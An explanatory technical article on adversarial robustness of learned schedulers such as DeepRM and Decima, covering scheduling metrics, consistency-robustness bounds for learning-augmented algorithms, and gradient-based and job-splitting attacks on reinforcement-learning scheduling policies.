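# Adversarial robustness of learned schedulers and other learned systems policies

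## What learned schedulers do and how their failures are measured

A scheduler is the part of a computer system that decides which piece of work runs next, and on which machine. Other components make similar decisions. An autoscaler sets how many servers stay on, a congestion controller sets how fast a computer sends data into a network, and a traffic-engineering system sets which paths the data takes. Engineers have mostly written the rules for these decisions by hand. Over the past decade, researchers have also trained neural networks to make the decisions, and in simulation the neural networks often beat the handwritten rules on average. Research on adversarial robustness concerns what happens to that advantage when a neural network's input changes, either by accident or because someone changed it to do damage.

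A *learned policy* is a decision procedure trained from data, usually a neural network, that maps measurements of a system to an action. A *rule-based policy* is a decision procedure that people wrote. A policy's *observation* is the set of measurements it acts on, and these may differ from the true state of the system. A *perturbation* is a bounded change to the observation, to a job's description or to the environment. An *adversarial input* is one that a person or a search program picked to make a policy perform badly, so the term doesn't imply a real attacker. Every policy does badly on some inputs, so a learned policy's result means little unless researchers compare it with the result of another policy, the *comparator*, which is usually rule-based.

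Few of these networks run real data centers. They are usually trained with reinforcement learning. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) reports that this method has no production use at scale in orchestration, the work of placing, scaling and connecting the programs on a cluster. Much of the evidence about how these networks fail therefore comes from simulators.

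### A queue of jobs and the usual rules

The textbook chapter *Scheduling* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2020) shows how much order matters with three jobs that arrive together at one processor. One needs 100 seconds and the other two need 10 seconds each. If the long job goes first, the jobs finish after 100, 110 and 120 seconds, so the mean *job completion time*, measured from a job's arrival to its finish, is 110 seconds. If the long job goes last, they finish after 10, 20 and 120 seconds, and the mean falls to 50. Putting the long job first is a *misordering*. The processor does the same work, but the mean job completion time rises by an amount that depends on the lengths of the jobs that change places.

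*Slowdown* and *makespan* also describe the same schedule. Slowdown is a job's completion time divided by the time it would take if it ran alone, so a 10-second job that finishes after 110 seconds has a slowdown of 11. Makespan is the time until the last job finishes.

| Order of work | Mean job completion time | Mean slowdown | Makespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long job first | 110 s | 8.0 | 120 s |
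| Short jobs first | 50 s | 1.4 | 120 s |
| One-second turns | 59.7 s | 2.4 | 120 s |

A study that reported only makespan would find nothing wrong with the first row.

*First come, first served* produces the first row if the long job arrives a moment before the others. *Shortest job first* produces the second row, and no order gives a lower mean completion time when all the jobs are present at the start and the scheduler knows their lengths. Schedulers rarely know the lengths. *Deep Reinforcement Agent for Scheduling in HPC* (2021) explains that supercomputer users must supply an estimate of the runtime along with the number of machines they want. *Round robin* produces the third row by giving each job a short turn and moving on to the next. It doesn't need to know the lengths, but it does poorly when jobs are alike. For example, three 5-second jobs finish after 14 seconds on average under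 round robin and after 10 under shortest job first.

Real jobs also arrive at different times. Suppose the two short jobs arrive 10 seconds after the long one starts. Shortest job first then averages 103 seconds if it cannot interrupt running work, and 50 if it can.

*Packing* rules schedule jobs that need several resources at once. The scheduler scores each job by multiplying the amount of each resource it needs by the amount free and adding the products, then runs the job with the highest score. With 8 processors and 2 units of memory free, a job that needs 4 processors and 1 unit of memory scores 34, and one that needs 1 processor and 2 units scores 12. The Tetris scheduler combines packing with a preference for short jobs.

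Autoscalers mostly use *threshold scaling*, which adds a server when load rises above a set level, such as 50%, and removes one when load drops below it. With only a threshold, an autoscaler can repeatedly add and remove servers if its load readings are old. The autoscaler in Kubernetes, the most widely deployed system for running programs on a cluster, guards against this. In the configuration Khilji and colleagues use, it ignores deviations within 10% of the target and waits 300 seconds before removing capacity.

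### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and reward. At each step the policy reads the state of the system, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that reflects how well the system is doing; nobody labels the right action. The policy is a function π(s, a), the probability of action a in state s, and the adjustable numbers inside the neural network, written together as θ, determine it. Training runs the policy many times in a simulator and then adjusts θ:

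θ ← θ + α Σ ∇log π(s, a) · (v − b)

The sum is over the steps of a run, v is the total reward that followed the action, b is the average reward from the same point onward in comparable runs, and α is a small step size. The update makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than this average, and less likely if it led to less.

The scheduler uses a neural network because a table of all cases would be too large. In *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016) put the number of state-action pairs in their small problem at up to 2^100. They justify the approximation by arguing that a policy should act similarly in similar states. An adversarial perturbation is an attempt to find similar states in which the trained network acts differently.

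### One decision in DeepRM

DeepRM, Mao and colleagues' scheduler, treats a cluster as one pool of processors and memory. Each job arrives with a known duration and a known demand for each resource. The network's input includes an image for each resource, with time along one side and units of the resource along the other. Colored blocks show the jobs scheduled over the next 20 timesteps. Ten job slots show the demands of the first ten waiting jobs in the same way, and a counter records how many more are waiting, up to 60. The network has a single hidden layer of 20 neurons. It outputs eleven probabilities, one for each slot and one for a "void" action, which starts no more jobs for now.

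Suppose slot 3 holds a job that needs a quarter of the processors for two timesteps. If the policy picks it, the simulator books the job at the earliest time its demands fit, redraws the cluster image and runs the network again. The clock advances only when the policy picks void or a job that does not fit, so the policy can start several jobs at the same moment without choosing among all 1,024 subsets of ten jobs.

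The reward at each timestep is minus the sum of 1/T over all jobs in the system, where T is a job's duration. A job that stays for C timesteps therefore reduces the total reward by C/T, which is its slowdown, so a policy that maximizes total reward minimizes mean slowdown.

At a load of 110% of capacity, DeepRM used the void action in 23.4% of timesteps to hold back a job that would have fitted. The job was nearly always long, and the space went to short jobs that arrived later. The rules in the comparison cannot hold jobs back this way because they always fill free space. For the same reason, a false reading could not make them leave a machine idle while a job that appeared to fit was waiting, but it might make DeepRM do so.

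### One decision in Decima

Large data-processing jobs have internal structure that DeepRM does not model. In Spark, a common system for such jobs, each job is a graph of *stages*, and a stage can start only when the stages it depends on have finished. Worker processes called *executors* run the tasks within a stage. The scheduler chooses which stage to run next and how many executors that stage's job may hold. Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters*, trained a policy called Decima to make both choices.

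Suppose a stage finishes and frees some executors. For every stage in every waiting job, Decima reads five features: the number of tasks left, their average duration, the number of executors now at work on the stage, the number available, and whether the available ones already belong to the job. A *graph neural network*, a network that passes information along the links of a graph, then turns these features x into a summary vector e for each stage v:

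e(v) = g( Σ f(e(u)) ) + x(v)

The sum runs over the stages u that directly depend on v, and f and g are small neural networks that Decima uses for every stage. The calculation starts at the end of the job and works backward, so a stage's vector can carry information about all the work that depends on it, directly or indirectly. Other vectors summarize each job and the whole cluster.

Another small network uses these vectors to compute a score for each runnable stage. A *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities by raising e, the base of natural logarithms, to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the only two runnable stages score 2.0 and 1.9, their probabilities are about 52% and 48%, and a slight change in one feature may be enough to reverse their order. A separate score sets an upper limit on the number of executors for the chosen stage's job. The scheduler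 assigns free executors to the stage until the job reaches that limit, then runs the network again if any remain. A decision takes less than 15 milliseconds.

Decima's reward is the negative of the number of jobs in the system times the time since the last action, so training to maximize it reduces mean job completion time. On a 25-machine Spark cluster, Mao and colleagues measured a mean job completion time 21% lower than that of the best hand-tuned rule. When they trained for makespan instead, the policy stopped prioritizing short jobs, and many jobs finished together at the end. Decima cannot interrupt a running task, and DeepRM cannot interrupt a running job, so neither can undo a wrong choice until that task or job finishes.

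### Variants and other systems

A network like DeepRM's takes the queue as input in numbered slots, so a job's probability of being chosen may change when it moves up a place. *RLScheduler* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) avoids this weakness in a scheduler for supercomputers by applying the same small network to each waiting job separately and comparing the scores, so that probability does not depend on the job's position.

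A scheduler can also learn only part of its policy. Kubernetes and similar systems first filter out the machines that cannot take a job, then rank the rest by a weighted sum of scoring rules. *Learning to Score* (Asenov, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to set only the weights, which improved performance in simulation by 33% on average over fixed weights. The filters stay in place, so an error in the weights can send a job to a poorly suited machine but not to one that lacks the capacity.

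Learned policies for other systems tasks differ from job schedulers only in their inputs and outputs. A learned autoscaler reads utilization and queue length, then adds a server, removes one or does nothing. A learned congestion controller reads recent delays and packet losses, then raises or lowers its sending rate. It is rewarded for data delivered and penalized for delay and loss. A traffic engineering policy reads the demand between each pair of sites and splits it over the available paths. Operators judge the result by how full the busiest link gets.

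### Where the input can change

A change to the *observation* alters what the policy reads about the system without altering the system itself. An attacker with access to the monitoring data could cause one, and so could a faulty sensor. Ordinary operation also causes such changes all the time, because monitoring systems sample and average their readings, which can be seconds old when they reach the policy. Khilji and colleagues argue that the everyday jitter in production measurements is comparable in size to the perturbations in attack research. But an attacker picks the direction that most changes the network's output, while jitter has no preferred direction.

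A user can change *what they declare about a job* without breaking into the system. On a supercomputer, the user enters the job's processors, runtime and memory in a submission form. Zhang's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Deep Learning and Job Scheduling in Clusters*, shows that a user can craft small changes to a job's features or structure so that a learned scheduler gives it more resources and starts it sooner. Honest users also enter wrong values, since a runtime estimate is a guess. Where the description comes from records of earlier runs, as Decima's task durations can, it can be wrong because of a measurement fault or because a recurring job one day receives ten times its usual data. Heavy load alone does not make the description wrong. Rule-based schedulers are vulnerable too, since shortest job first orders jobs by the runtime the user entered.

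The *environment* is what actually happens, whatever is reported about it, including how often jobs arrive, how long they run, and which machines fail. A policy can receive accurate measurements and still do badly because its training did not include the conditions it faces. The usual cause is an ordinary change in load, such as a product launch or a new large customer. Mao and colleagues tested Decima on jobs that arrived every 45 seconds on average. Its mean job completion time was 65 seconds when it had been trained at that rate, but 105 seconds when it had been trained on arrivals every 75 seconds. The best rule-based scheduler averaged 91 seconds. An attacker can also change the environment by submitting real jobs or sending real traffic in an awkward pattern. A faulty sensor can do so only indirectly, when its wrong readings cause the policy to take actions that let a backlog build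 up.

### Three measures of failure

The *decision flip rate* is the share of states in which a perturbation changes the action the policy takes. A researcher measures it by giving the network the true input and the altered input for the same state and comparing the most probable action under each. This takes little compute because no workload has to run to completion. The metric suits changes to observations and declarations, but it has no clear meaning for a change of environment, because there is no second reading of the same state to compare.

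The *aggregate outcome* is the system-level result over a whole run, such as mean job completion time, total cost or link utilization. Failure is measured by how much the perturbation changes this result. The perturbed and unperturbed runs must use the same jobs, because results can vary enormously between sets of jobs even without a perturbation. Zhang and colleagues ran shortest job first, with no change to the rule, on successive stretches of 256 jobs from a real cluster's log. Mean slowdown stayed near 1 most of the time but reached about 80,000 in the worst stretch.

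The *gap to the optimum* is the difference between the best achievable result on an input and the policy's result. It distinguishes a bad policy from a hard input, but measuring it requires knowing the best result, which no known method can compute efficiently for large batch scheduling problems. Researchers therefore use it on small cases, or on problems such as traffic engineering where standard solvers can find the optimum.

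These measures can give opposite results for the same policy. In the queue of 10-, 10- and 100-second jobs, a perturbation that makes the policy start with the other 10-second job changes the first decision but leaves the mean completion time at 50 seconds. One that makes it start with the 100-second job also changes the first decision, but raises the mean to 110 seconds. Khilji and colleagues saw harmless changes on a large scale in DeepRM, which changed its action in about 70% of states under attack but still outperformed its comparator.

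A low flip rate can also accompany a large slowdown. Suppose 99 one-second jobs and one 1,000-second job are waiting, and one false reading makes the policy run the long job first. If the policy chooses correctly from then on, the flip rate is 1%, but mean completion time rises from about 60 seconds to about 1,050.

A policy that always runs the longest job first, regardless of the monitoring data about the machines, scores perfectly on two of the measures when those data are perturbed, because its decisions and its outcome never change. But on the three-job queue it is 60 seconds worse than the optimum. Doubling the length of every job raises the mean for shortest job first from 50 seconds to 100. This looks like a collapse in the aggregate outcome, but the gap to the optimum is still zero.

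Even once a measure of failure is chosen, the result can depend on the performance metric it is applied to. Mao and colleagues trained DeepRM to minimize slowdown and tested it at a load of 130% of capacity. Its mean slowdown was 2.81, well below the 4.59 of their version of Tetris and the 4.89 of shortest job first. But its mean job completion time was 17.55 timesteps, longer than the 16.25 of Tetris and the 16.59 of shortest job first.

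## Theory: what a wrong order costs

In the simplest setting, with one machine and all the jobs present at the start, we can calculate exactly how much a wrong order worsens the schedule. We can also calculate how large a false reading must be to cause a wrong order. Both calculations rely on a fact about pairs of jobs.

### The cost of swapping two jobs

The sum of the completion times is easier to work with than the mean. If the machine runs one job at a time, each job finishes after its own length plus the lengths of all the jobs that ran before it. The sum therefore contains every job's own length once, plus one term for each pair of jobs:

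sum of completion times = Σ (length of each job) + Σ (length of whichever job in each pair runs first)

Job order affects only the second part. If two jobs have lengths a and b, with a < b, their term is a when the shorter job runs first and b when the longer one does. Running them in the wrong order adds b − a, however many other jobs run in between.

If three jobs of 1, 2 and 10 seconds run shortest first, they finish after 1, 3 and 13 seconds, a total of 17. Swapping the two short jobs changes the finish times to 2, 3 and 13 seconds, a total of 18. If the long job runs first and the other two follow in order, they finish after 10, 11 and 13 seconds, a total of 34. Two pairs are now in the wrong order, and they add 9 and 8 seconds. Putting the long job first therefore adds 17 times as much to the total as swapping the two short ones.

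*Permutation Predictions for Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling* (Lindermayr and Megow, 2022) uses the sum of these pair costs to measure how bad a predicted order is. On one machine with no later arrivals, this sum equals the gap to the optimum. The total error in the predicted lengths is a poorer guide. If the true lengths are 1, 2, 3, ..., n and every prediction is one too low, the total error is n, but the order is right and the schedule is still optimal.

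### How far a false reading can move a job

Suppose shortest job first orders jobs by length estimates that are each off by at most ε. It can run a longer job before a shorter one only if the longer job's estimate is no greater than the shorter job's, which requires their true lengths to differ by at most 2ε. Each pair swapped this way adds at most 2ε to the sum of completion times. With n jobs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the mean completion time rises by at most (n − 1)ε.

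For the three jobs above, the worst outcomes are as follows, if ties also go the wrong way.

| Largest error in any length | Worst order | Sum of completion times |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 s | 1, 2, 10 | 17 s |
| 0.5 s to just under 4 s | 2, 1, 10 | 18 s |
| 4 s to just under 4.5 s | 1, 10, 2 | 25 s |
| 4.5 s or more | 10, 2, 1 | 35 s |

The 10-second job cannot move to the front until ε reaches 4.5, when it and the 1-second job can both appear to need 5.5 seconds. Small errors can therefore swap only jobs of similar length, which adds little waiting time. This gives little protection if users can declare whatever they like, since someone who enters half a second for the 10-second job has made an error of 9.5.

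### Why a neural scorer lacks this protection

A function's *Lipschitz constant* L limits how steep it can be: changing the input by ε never changes the output by more than Lε. For a network that reads many measurements, let ε be the largest change to any one of them. Each score then moves by at most Lε. The top score can fall by that amount while the runner-up rises by the same amount, so the network's choice is certain to survive only while

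ε < m / (2L)

where m, the *margin*, is the difference between the two scores. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the general theorem. The divisor depends on how one measures the change. For its Euclidean length, the divisor is √2·L, which is the version that Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved for image classifiers. If two stages in Decima scored 2.0 and 1.9 and L were 10, the choice would be safe only against changes smaller than 0.005.

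The same condition applies to shortest job first. Its score is the negative of the job's length, its L is 1, and its margin is the difference between two lengths, so the safe error is again half that difference. This margin also equals the total waiting time added by running the longer of the two jobs first, whereas a neural network's margin need not be related to that added time. Suppose a network with L = 1 gives the 1-, 2- and 10-second jobs scores of 1.000, 0.995 and 0.990. The order is correct, but an error just above 0.005 may be enough to put the 10-second job first. Shortest job first would need an error 900 times as large to do the same.

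Training might still produce wide margins where they matter, because serious mistakes reduce the reward more than minor ones do. This is consistent with DeepRM keeping its lead under attack even though most of its actions changed. However, no theorem guarantees such margins for the next queue. Unlike shortest job first, a network like Decima's summarizes the whole cluster before scoring, so a false reading about one job can shift the scores of all the others.

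The margin condition is hard to use in practice because L is usually unknown. Multiplying the layers' constants gives only a loose upper limit. For an ordinary image network, Tsuzuku and colleagues calculated a limit about 40 times the steepest slope they could find, which makes the guaranteed range about 40 times too small. Engineers can instead build networks with a small, known L, or use a solver to check a property of a given network directly. Even a tight guarantee covers only stability. Brau and colleagues point out that a confidently wrong model stays wrong throughout the guaranteed range.

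### Following predicted lengths

A scheduler can also use machine learning only to predict job lengths and order the jobs by a hand-written rule, as some language model servers do. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024), a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper, analyzes this arrangement. In its model, one machine runs jobs that are all present at the start. The scheduler can interrupt and resume any job without penalty, but it learns a job's true length only when the job ends. An algorithm's *competitive ratio* is its sum of completion times divided by the smallest possible sum, in the worst case.

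The obvious algorithm runs the jobs in order of predicted length. Let η be the total prediction error, the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and true lengths, and choose the unit of time so that the shortest job lasts at least 1. Kumar and colleagues bound the damage in three steps:

1. If the algorithm runs a pair in the wrong order, the longer job's prediction was no greater than the shorter one's. The two prediction errors together must then be at least as large as the true difference in length, which is the cost of the swap.
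2. Each job belongs to n − 1 pairs, so its error counts at most n − 1 times. All the swaps together therefore cost at most (n − 1)η.
3. The best possible sum is at least 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2, because no job is shorter than 1. Dividing the extra cost by this sum gives a ratio of at most 1 + 2(n − 1)η/(n(n + 1)), which is less than 1 + 2η/n.

The bound is nearly exact when many jobs of length 1 wait behind one that is slightly longer. In other cases it can be very loose. If the 10-second job in the example has a predicted length of 0.5 seconds, η is 9.5 and the bound is 7.3, but the true ratio is 34/17, or 2.

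The formula grows without limit as η grows, but the true ratio cannot exceed n, because any algorithm that keeps the machine busy has a sum at most n times the best. Following predictions can bring the ratio arbitrarily close to n when they put one enormous job ahead of n − 1 tiny ones. In the earlier queue of 99 one-second jobs and one 1,000-second job, running the long job first gives a ratio of about 17. Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, proved that any algorithm that is optimal whenever the predictions are right has a worst-case ratio of at least n.

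### Round robin as a safeguard

Round robin doesn't use predicted lengths, so errors in them don't affect it. If its turns are very short, two jobs of different lengths get equal shares until the shorter one finishes, and each delays the other by the shorter length. Each pair therefore adds twice the shorter length to the sum of completion times, whereas in the best order it adds the shorter length once. Each job's own length counts once in both cases, so the sum under round robin is always less than twice the best sum. The worst case is n equal jobs, for which the ratio is 2n/(n + 1). No deterministic algorithm without predictions has a better guarantee.

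Round robin finishes jobs of 1, 2 and 10 seconds after 3, 5 and 13 seconds, a total of 21. Shortest job first has a lower total when its estimates of the job lengths are each off by less than 4 seconds, but with larger errors its total can be higher than round robin's.

Kumar and colleagues combine the two methods in *preferential round robin*. A fraction λ of the machine's time goes to the unfinished job with the shortest predicted length, and the remaining 1 − λ is shared equally among all unfinished jobs. Each method now runs at a fraction of full speed, which stretches its schedule by 1/λ or 1/(1 − λ). Work done by the other method can only shorten what is left. Both guarantees therefore hold at once, and the ratio is at most the smaller of

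(1/λ)(1 + 2η/n) and 2/(1 − λ)

The second number does not depend on η, so it is the algorithm's *robustness*, the ratio it guarantees however bad the predictions are. The algorithm's *consistency* is the ratio it guarantees when the predictions are right. The first formula gives a consistency of 1/λ, but a more careful proof lowers it to (1 + λ)/(2λ). This lower ratio holds whenever the predicted order is right, even if the predicted lengths are wrong.

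With λ = 1/2, the consistency is 1.5 and the robustness is 4. In the three-job example, this mixture gives a total of 18.3 seconds if the order is right and 29 if the long job appears shortest. Following the predictions alone gives 17 and 34. The mixture therefore adds 1.3 seconds when the predictions are good and saves 5 when they are bad, though round robin alone would have kept the total at 21. In general, a mixture guarantees a better ratio than round robin's 2 under good predictions only if λ exceeds 1/3, which makes its robustness worse than 3.

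Kumar and colleagues also simulated 50 jobs with lengths from 1 to 22,352. Running the jobs in predicted order did very well when the prediction errors were small but got worse quickly as the errors grew. Preferential round robin with λ = 1/2 did no worse than round robin even when the errors were very large. The simulated errors were random and milder than those the guarantee allows for.

### The exact price of the safeguard

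Preferential round robin shares the machine at a fixed rate even when there is little risk to guard against. *Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling with Progress Bars* (Benomar, Cosson and colleagues, 2025) improved on it by changing when the machine is shared. Its algorithm shares the machine equally until some job has received a set fraction α of its predicted length, then runs that job alone up to the predicted length. If the job still hasn't finished, it waits until the others catch up. The algorithm has consistency 1 + α and robustness 1 + 1/α.

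Benomar and Perchet found the exact limit in *Pareto-optimal Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling with Predictions* (October 2026). At every moment, their proof compares the total time that all jobs have spent in the system so far with the lowest total that would have been possible if every unfinished job ended at that moment. If the first total exceeded R times the second, an adversary could end all the unfinished jobs immediately, and a deterministic algorithm could not have foreseen it. Any deterministic algorithm with robustness R must therefore keep the first total within R times the second throughout, even when the predictions are right.

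With 100 jobs waiting, for example, running one of them alone for a second adds 100 seconds to the total. If the other 99 were about to finish almost instantly, the best sum would have been about 1 second. A robustness of 3 forbids this, so the algorithm has to give the other jobs some time. Benomar and Perchet's algorithm gives them only as much as the limit requires and otherwise runs the job that the prediction puts first. Its consistency is

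c(R) = R · (1 − (1 − (R + 2)/R²)^(R/(R + 2)))

for any R above 2, and no deterministic algorithm with robustness R can do better. The algorithm needs only a predicted order, and knowing the predicted lengths as well would not improve this limit. Algorithms that use lengths and make random choices can beat it.

In *Near-Optimal Consistency–Robustness Bounds for Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling*, Li, Christianson and Li (2026) independently came close to the same limit. Their algorithm starts with round robin, switches to the predicted order once it has used up the extra cost its consistency allows, and returns to round robin at the first prediction error. For any fixed number of jobs, its robustness is at most 1.5 times the best possible. The formulas in these papers give the following guarantees.

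| Algorithm | Consistency when robustness is 3 | Robustness when consistency is 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferential round robin | 2.00 | 22 |
| Benomar and colleagues | 1.50 | 21 |
| Li and colleagues | 1.20 | 5.1 |
| Benomar and Perchet | 1.16 | 4.8 |

The safeguard thus reduces performance much less than it seemed to in 2018. A scheduler that comes within 5% of the best sum under perfect predictions can keep its worst case below 5 times the best, whereas the original mixture guaranteed only a factor of 22.

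Consistency and robustness describe performance under perfect and arbitrarily bad predictions, but most real predictions fall in between. An algorithm can do very well on both measures and still be *brittle*, meaning that a tiny error removes the whole benefit of the predictions. Li and colleagues' basic algorithm is brittle because some predicted length is always slightly off, and the algorithm returns to round robin at the first mismatch. They also give a version that ignores relative errors up to a chosen tolerance τ, but this multiplies the robustness by (1 + τ)². The 2025 algorithm is also brittle in the form given above, but it has a smoother version with weaker robustness.

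Benomar and Perchet tested their algorithm on simulated queues of 100 jobs, with R set to 3. With accurate predictions, its sum averaged between 1.03 and 1.09 times the best sum. When they added noise somewhat larger than the mean job length to the predictions for one family of queues, the average rose to 1.53, still better than round robin. On queues with a few very long jobs and extremely noisy predictions, it did worse than some of the more cautious algorithms. Whether its performance always worsens gradually as the error grows remains an open problem.

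### Rules have bad inputs too

First come, first served runs jobs in arrival order, so it can run the long job first even when no reading is false, and with n jobs its ratio can approach n. Round robin does worst when jobs are identical, and a user can exploit it by splitting one job into ten to get ten turns in every round.

A small flaw in a scheduling rule can do as much damage as a thin margin in a network. When jobs arrive at random times and the scheduler knows their lengths, running the job with the least work remaining minimizes mean completion time. Scully, Grosof and Mitzenmacher (2021) proved in *Uniform Bounds for Scheduling with Job Size Estimates* that when the scheduler applies this rule to estimated lengths, the ratio of its mean completion time to the best possible can be arbitrarily large, even if the estimates are only slightly too low. Suppose a 1,000-second job has an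 estimate of 900 seconds. Once it has run for 900 seconds, its estimated remaining work is zero and then negative, so no new arrival can displace it, and one-second jobs wait behind it for the last 100 seconds.

*Preemptive shortest job first* avoids this problem by ranking each job by its original estimate, without subtracting the time already served. If every estimate is between β and α times the true length, its mean completion time is at most 1.5·α/β times the best possible. For estimates within 10% of the truth, that bound is about 1.8 times the best. The rule that subtracts time served has no such guarantee, even though it uses the same estimates.

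First come, first served and round robin both ignore declared lengths, so false lengths affect neither, but only round robin is guaranteed to stay within twice the lowest possible sum. So we learn little about a comparator when perturbing an input leaves its result unchanged, unless the comparator uses that input.

### Where the proofs stop

Nearly all these guarantees assume that the scheduler can interrupt jobs freely. Kumar and colleagues note that without interruption, no algorithm can offer a useful guarantee when job lengths are unknown. DeepRM and Decima cannot interrupt running work, so neither could simply adopt round robin as a safeguard. As a compromise, the algorithms in *Learning-Augmented Online Scheduling with Parsimonious Preemption* (2026) interrupt each job only a limited number of times on average when predictions are accurate.

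The pair-swap formula also fails on more than one machine. Suppose two machines take the 1-, 2- and 10-second jobs from a single queue. If the shortest jobs go first, the three jobs finish after 1, 2 and 11 seconds, a total of 14. If the 10-second job goes first, it finishes after 10 seconds and the other two finish after 1 and 3 seconds, so the total is still 14. On one machine, putting the long job first doubled the total.

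Guarantees exist for several machines, but they are weaker. Lindermayr and Megow's mixture, with time split equally between the predictions and the safeguard, has a robustness of 4 on one machine, 6 on identical machines and 256 on machines that run different jobs at different speeds. The last two figures also hold when jobs arrive over time, but they use completion times measured from the start of the run instead of from each job's arrival, which makes delays to late arrivals look small. Scully and colleagues show that when waiting time is measured from arrival, no policy can guarantee a fixed ratio under arbitrarily bad estimates.

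When some jobs depend on others, running the shortest work first can be the wrong order. If ten almost instantaneous jobs are waiting for a 2-second stage to finish, that stage should run before a 1-second job that nothing depends on. The sum of completion times is about 25 seconds if the stage runs first and 34 if the 1-second job does. In Spark jobs like those Decima schedules, a false reading about one stage can therefore delay much other work, and the difference between two stage lengths doesn't measure the harm.

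The proofs also assume that the jobs and predictions are fixed in advance. In a running system, one bad decision can leave a backlog, which changes the next observation. The survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and Chen, 2026) lists errors that the system itself generates in this way among the field's open problems.

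## Experiments that alter what a learned scheduler reads

The margin between a network's two highest scores determines how large a change to the input is certain to be harmless. To find a harmful change, researchers usually use the network's *gradient*, which lists how fast the output changes as each input changes. The software that computes gradients with respect to the weights θ during training can also compute them with respect to the input.

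### Following the gradient

The *fast gradient sign method* takes a single step. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, and Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied it to policies that play Atari games from the screen image. Let x be the true input and a* the action the policy prefers for it. The loss J(x) = −log π(x, a*) rises as the policy becomes less likely to take that action. The altered input is

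x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x))

where ∇J(x) holds the slope of the loss for each input and "sign" replaces each slope with +1 or −1. Every input therefore moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

Suppose a network reads 1,000 measurements, the loss has a slope of 0.01 in each, and ε is 0.1. An attack that moves every measurement by ε in the direction that raises the loss increases it by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, which cuts the probability of the preferred action to about 37% of its former value. If each measurement instead moves by ε in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel, and the loss typically changes by about 0.03 and the probability by about 3%. Ordinary jitter can therefore be harmless at a size where an attack succeeds.

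Huang and colleagues attacked policies trained with three algorithms on four games. All the policies were vulnerable, though two of the algorithms seemed to produce more resistant ones. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that the attack also worked without access to the policy's parameters. It worked best when the limit applied to the total size of the changes instead of to each change. The attack then puts all of the allowed change into the few inputs to which the policy is most sensitive, much as if a few monitors in a cluster gave badly wrong readings.

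One step can miss, because the slopes at x may not hold a short distance away. The iterated form, *projected gradient descent*, takes many small steps and recomputes the slopes after each:

x(k+1) = P( x(k) + α · sign(∇J(x(k))) )

Here α is the step size, and P moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. The iterated form requires one gradient calculation per step and usually finds stronger perturbations. Both forms search for a perturbation that changes the action, but a different action need not worsen the schedule, as DeepRM's results under attack show.

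### From pixels to jobs

Unlike the pixels in an image, the features in a scheduler's input have different scales, are restricted in the values they can take, and are not all under an attacker's control.

Suppose Decima reads that a stage has 13 tasks left, that they average 2 seconds each, and that 4 executors are free. These features have different units, so the attacker needs a separate limit on the change to each one rather than a single ε. Adding 0.4 to the task count gives 13.4, which rounds back to 13, so the change is lost. The user who submits the job can influence its task count but not the number of free executors, so the attack must not change the executor count.

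The goal may differ too. A user who wants the scheduler to pick job j has to raise the probability of that particular choice. The step for each feature i that the user controls is then

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ · sign(slope of log π(x, j) in xᵢ)

followed by rounding to a valid value and a check that the choice really changed.

Dependency graphs are even harder to attack using gradients, because a dependency either exists or doesn't. One workaround treats each possible dependency as a number between 0 and 1, computes the gradient, and adds or removes the dependency with the largest expected effect. But a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and adding or removing a dependency is a large one, so the attacker must run the network again to measure the actual effect. The graph must also stay free of cycles, and the job must still compute the right result. Alternatively, the attacker can try edits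 directly, without using gradients.

A change to an image also naturally counts as small if a person can't see it. That test doesn't apply to a queue of jobs, so researchers have had to decide in each study of schedulers which changes are fair.

### A user who wants to go first

Zhang, Wang and Zomaya applied adversarial attacks to cluster scheduling in *Adversarial Attacks in a Deep Reinforcement Learning based Cluster Scheduler* (2020). In the attack from Zhang's thesis, the user uses the gradient to choose how to change a job. *Multi-level Explanation of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Scheduling* (Zhang, Wang and Zomaya, 2022) describes an attack that needs no gradient.

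Researchers trained a copy of Decima on jobs from TPC-H, a standard set of database queries, and recorded its choices as it ran 30 jobs on 5 executors. They then fitted simple models to those choices. When a free executor had already been working for a job, Decima kept it on that job in 89% of cases, which avoids the delay of starting afresh. When no job had that advantage, Decima tended to choose a job whose smallest runnable stage was short and had few tasks. A small set of decision trees based on such features correctly predicted which of two jobs Decima had chosen in 88% of cases.

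A user can exploit both habits by splitting a stage. In Spark, the tasks of a stage run the same code on different parts of the data, so the user can divide the data and turn one stage into two. Zhang, Wang and Zomaya split a stage of 13 tasks into stages of 1 and 12. Decima is more likely to start the one-task stage early, and once an executor has joined the job, the executor tends to stay for the other 12 tasks. The job finished 8.7% sooner with the split. They repeated the experiment with ten jobs, running each with and without a split alongside the same background jobs. Nine finished sooner with the split, and the average gain was 11.3%.

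They also used gradients to map how strongly each raw feature affected one of Decima's decisions. Most of the values were close to zero, so a gradient attack on that decision might have had little gradient to follow. The split, a much larger change, exploited a regular pattern in Decima's choices.

Zhang, Wang and Zomaya did not try the split jobs on a rule-based scheduler. The same trick would probably work on a rule that runs the shortest stage first. If each task takes 2 seconds, the original stage contains 26 seconds of work and the small piece only 2, so the piece would move ahead of every stage with between 2 and 26 seconds of work. The split would make no difference under a first-come, first-served rule. Decima's preference for small pieces of work also accounts for much of its success at reducing mean job completion time, so this weakness may come more from that preference than from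 the neural network.

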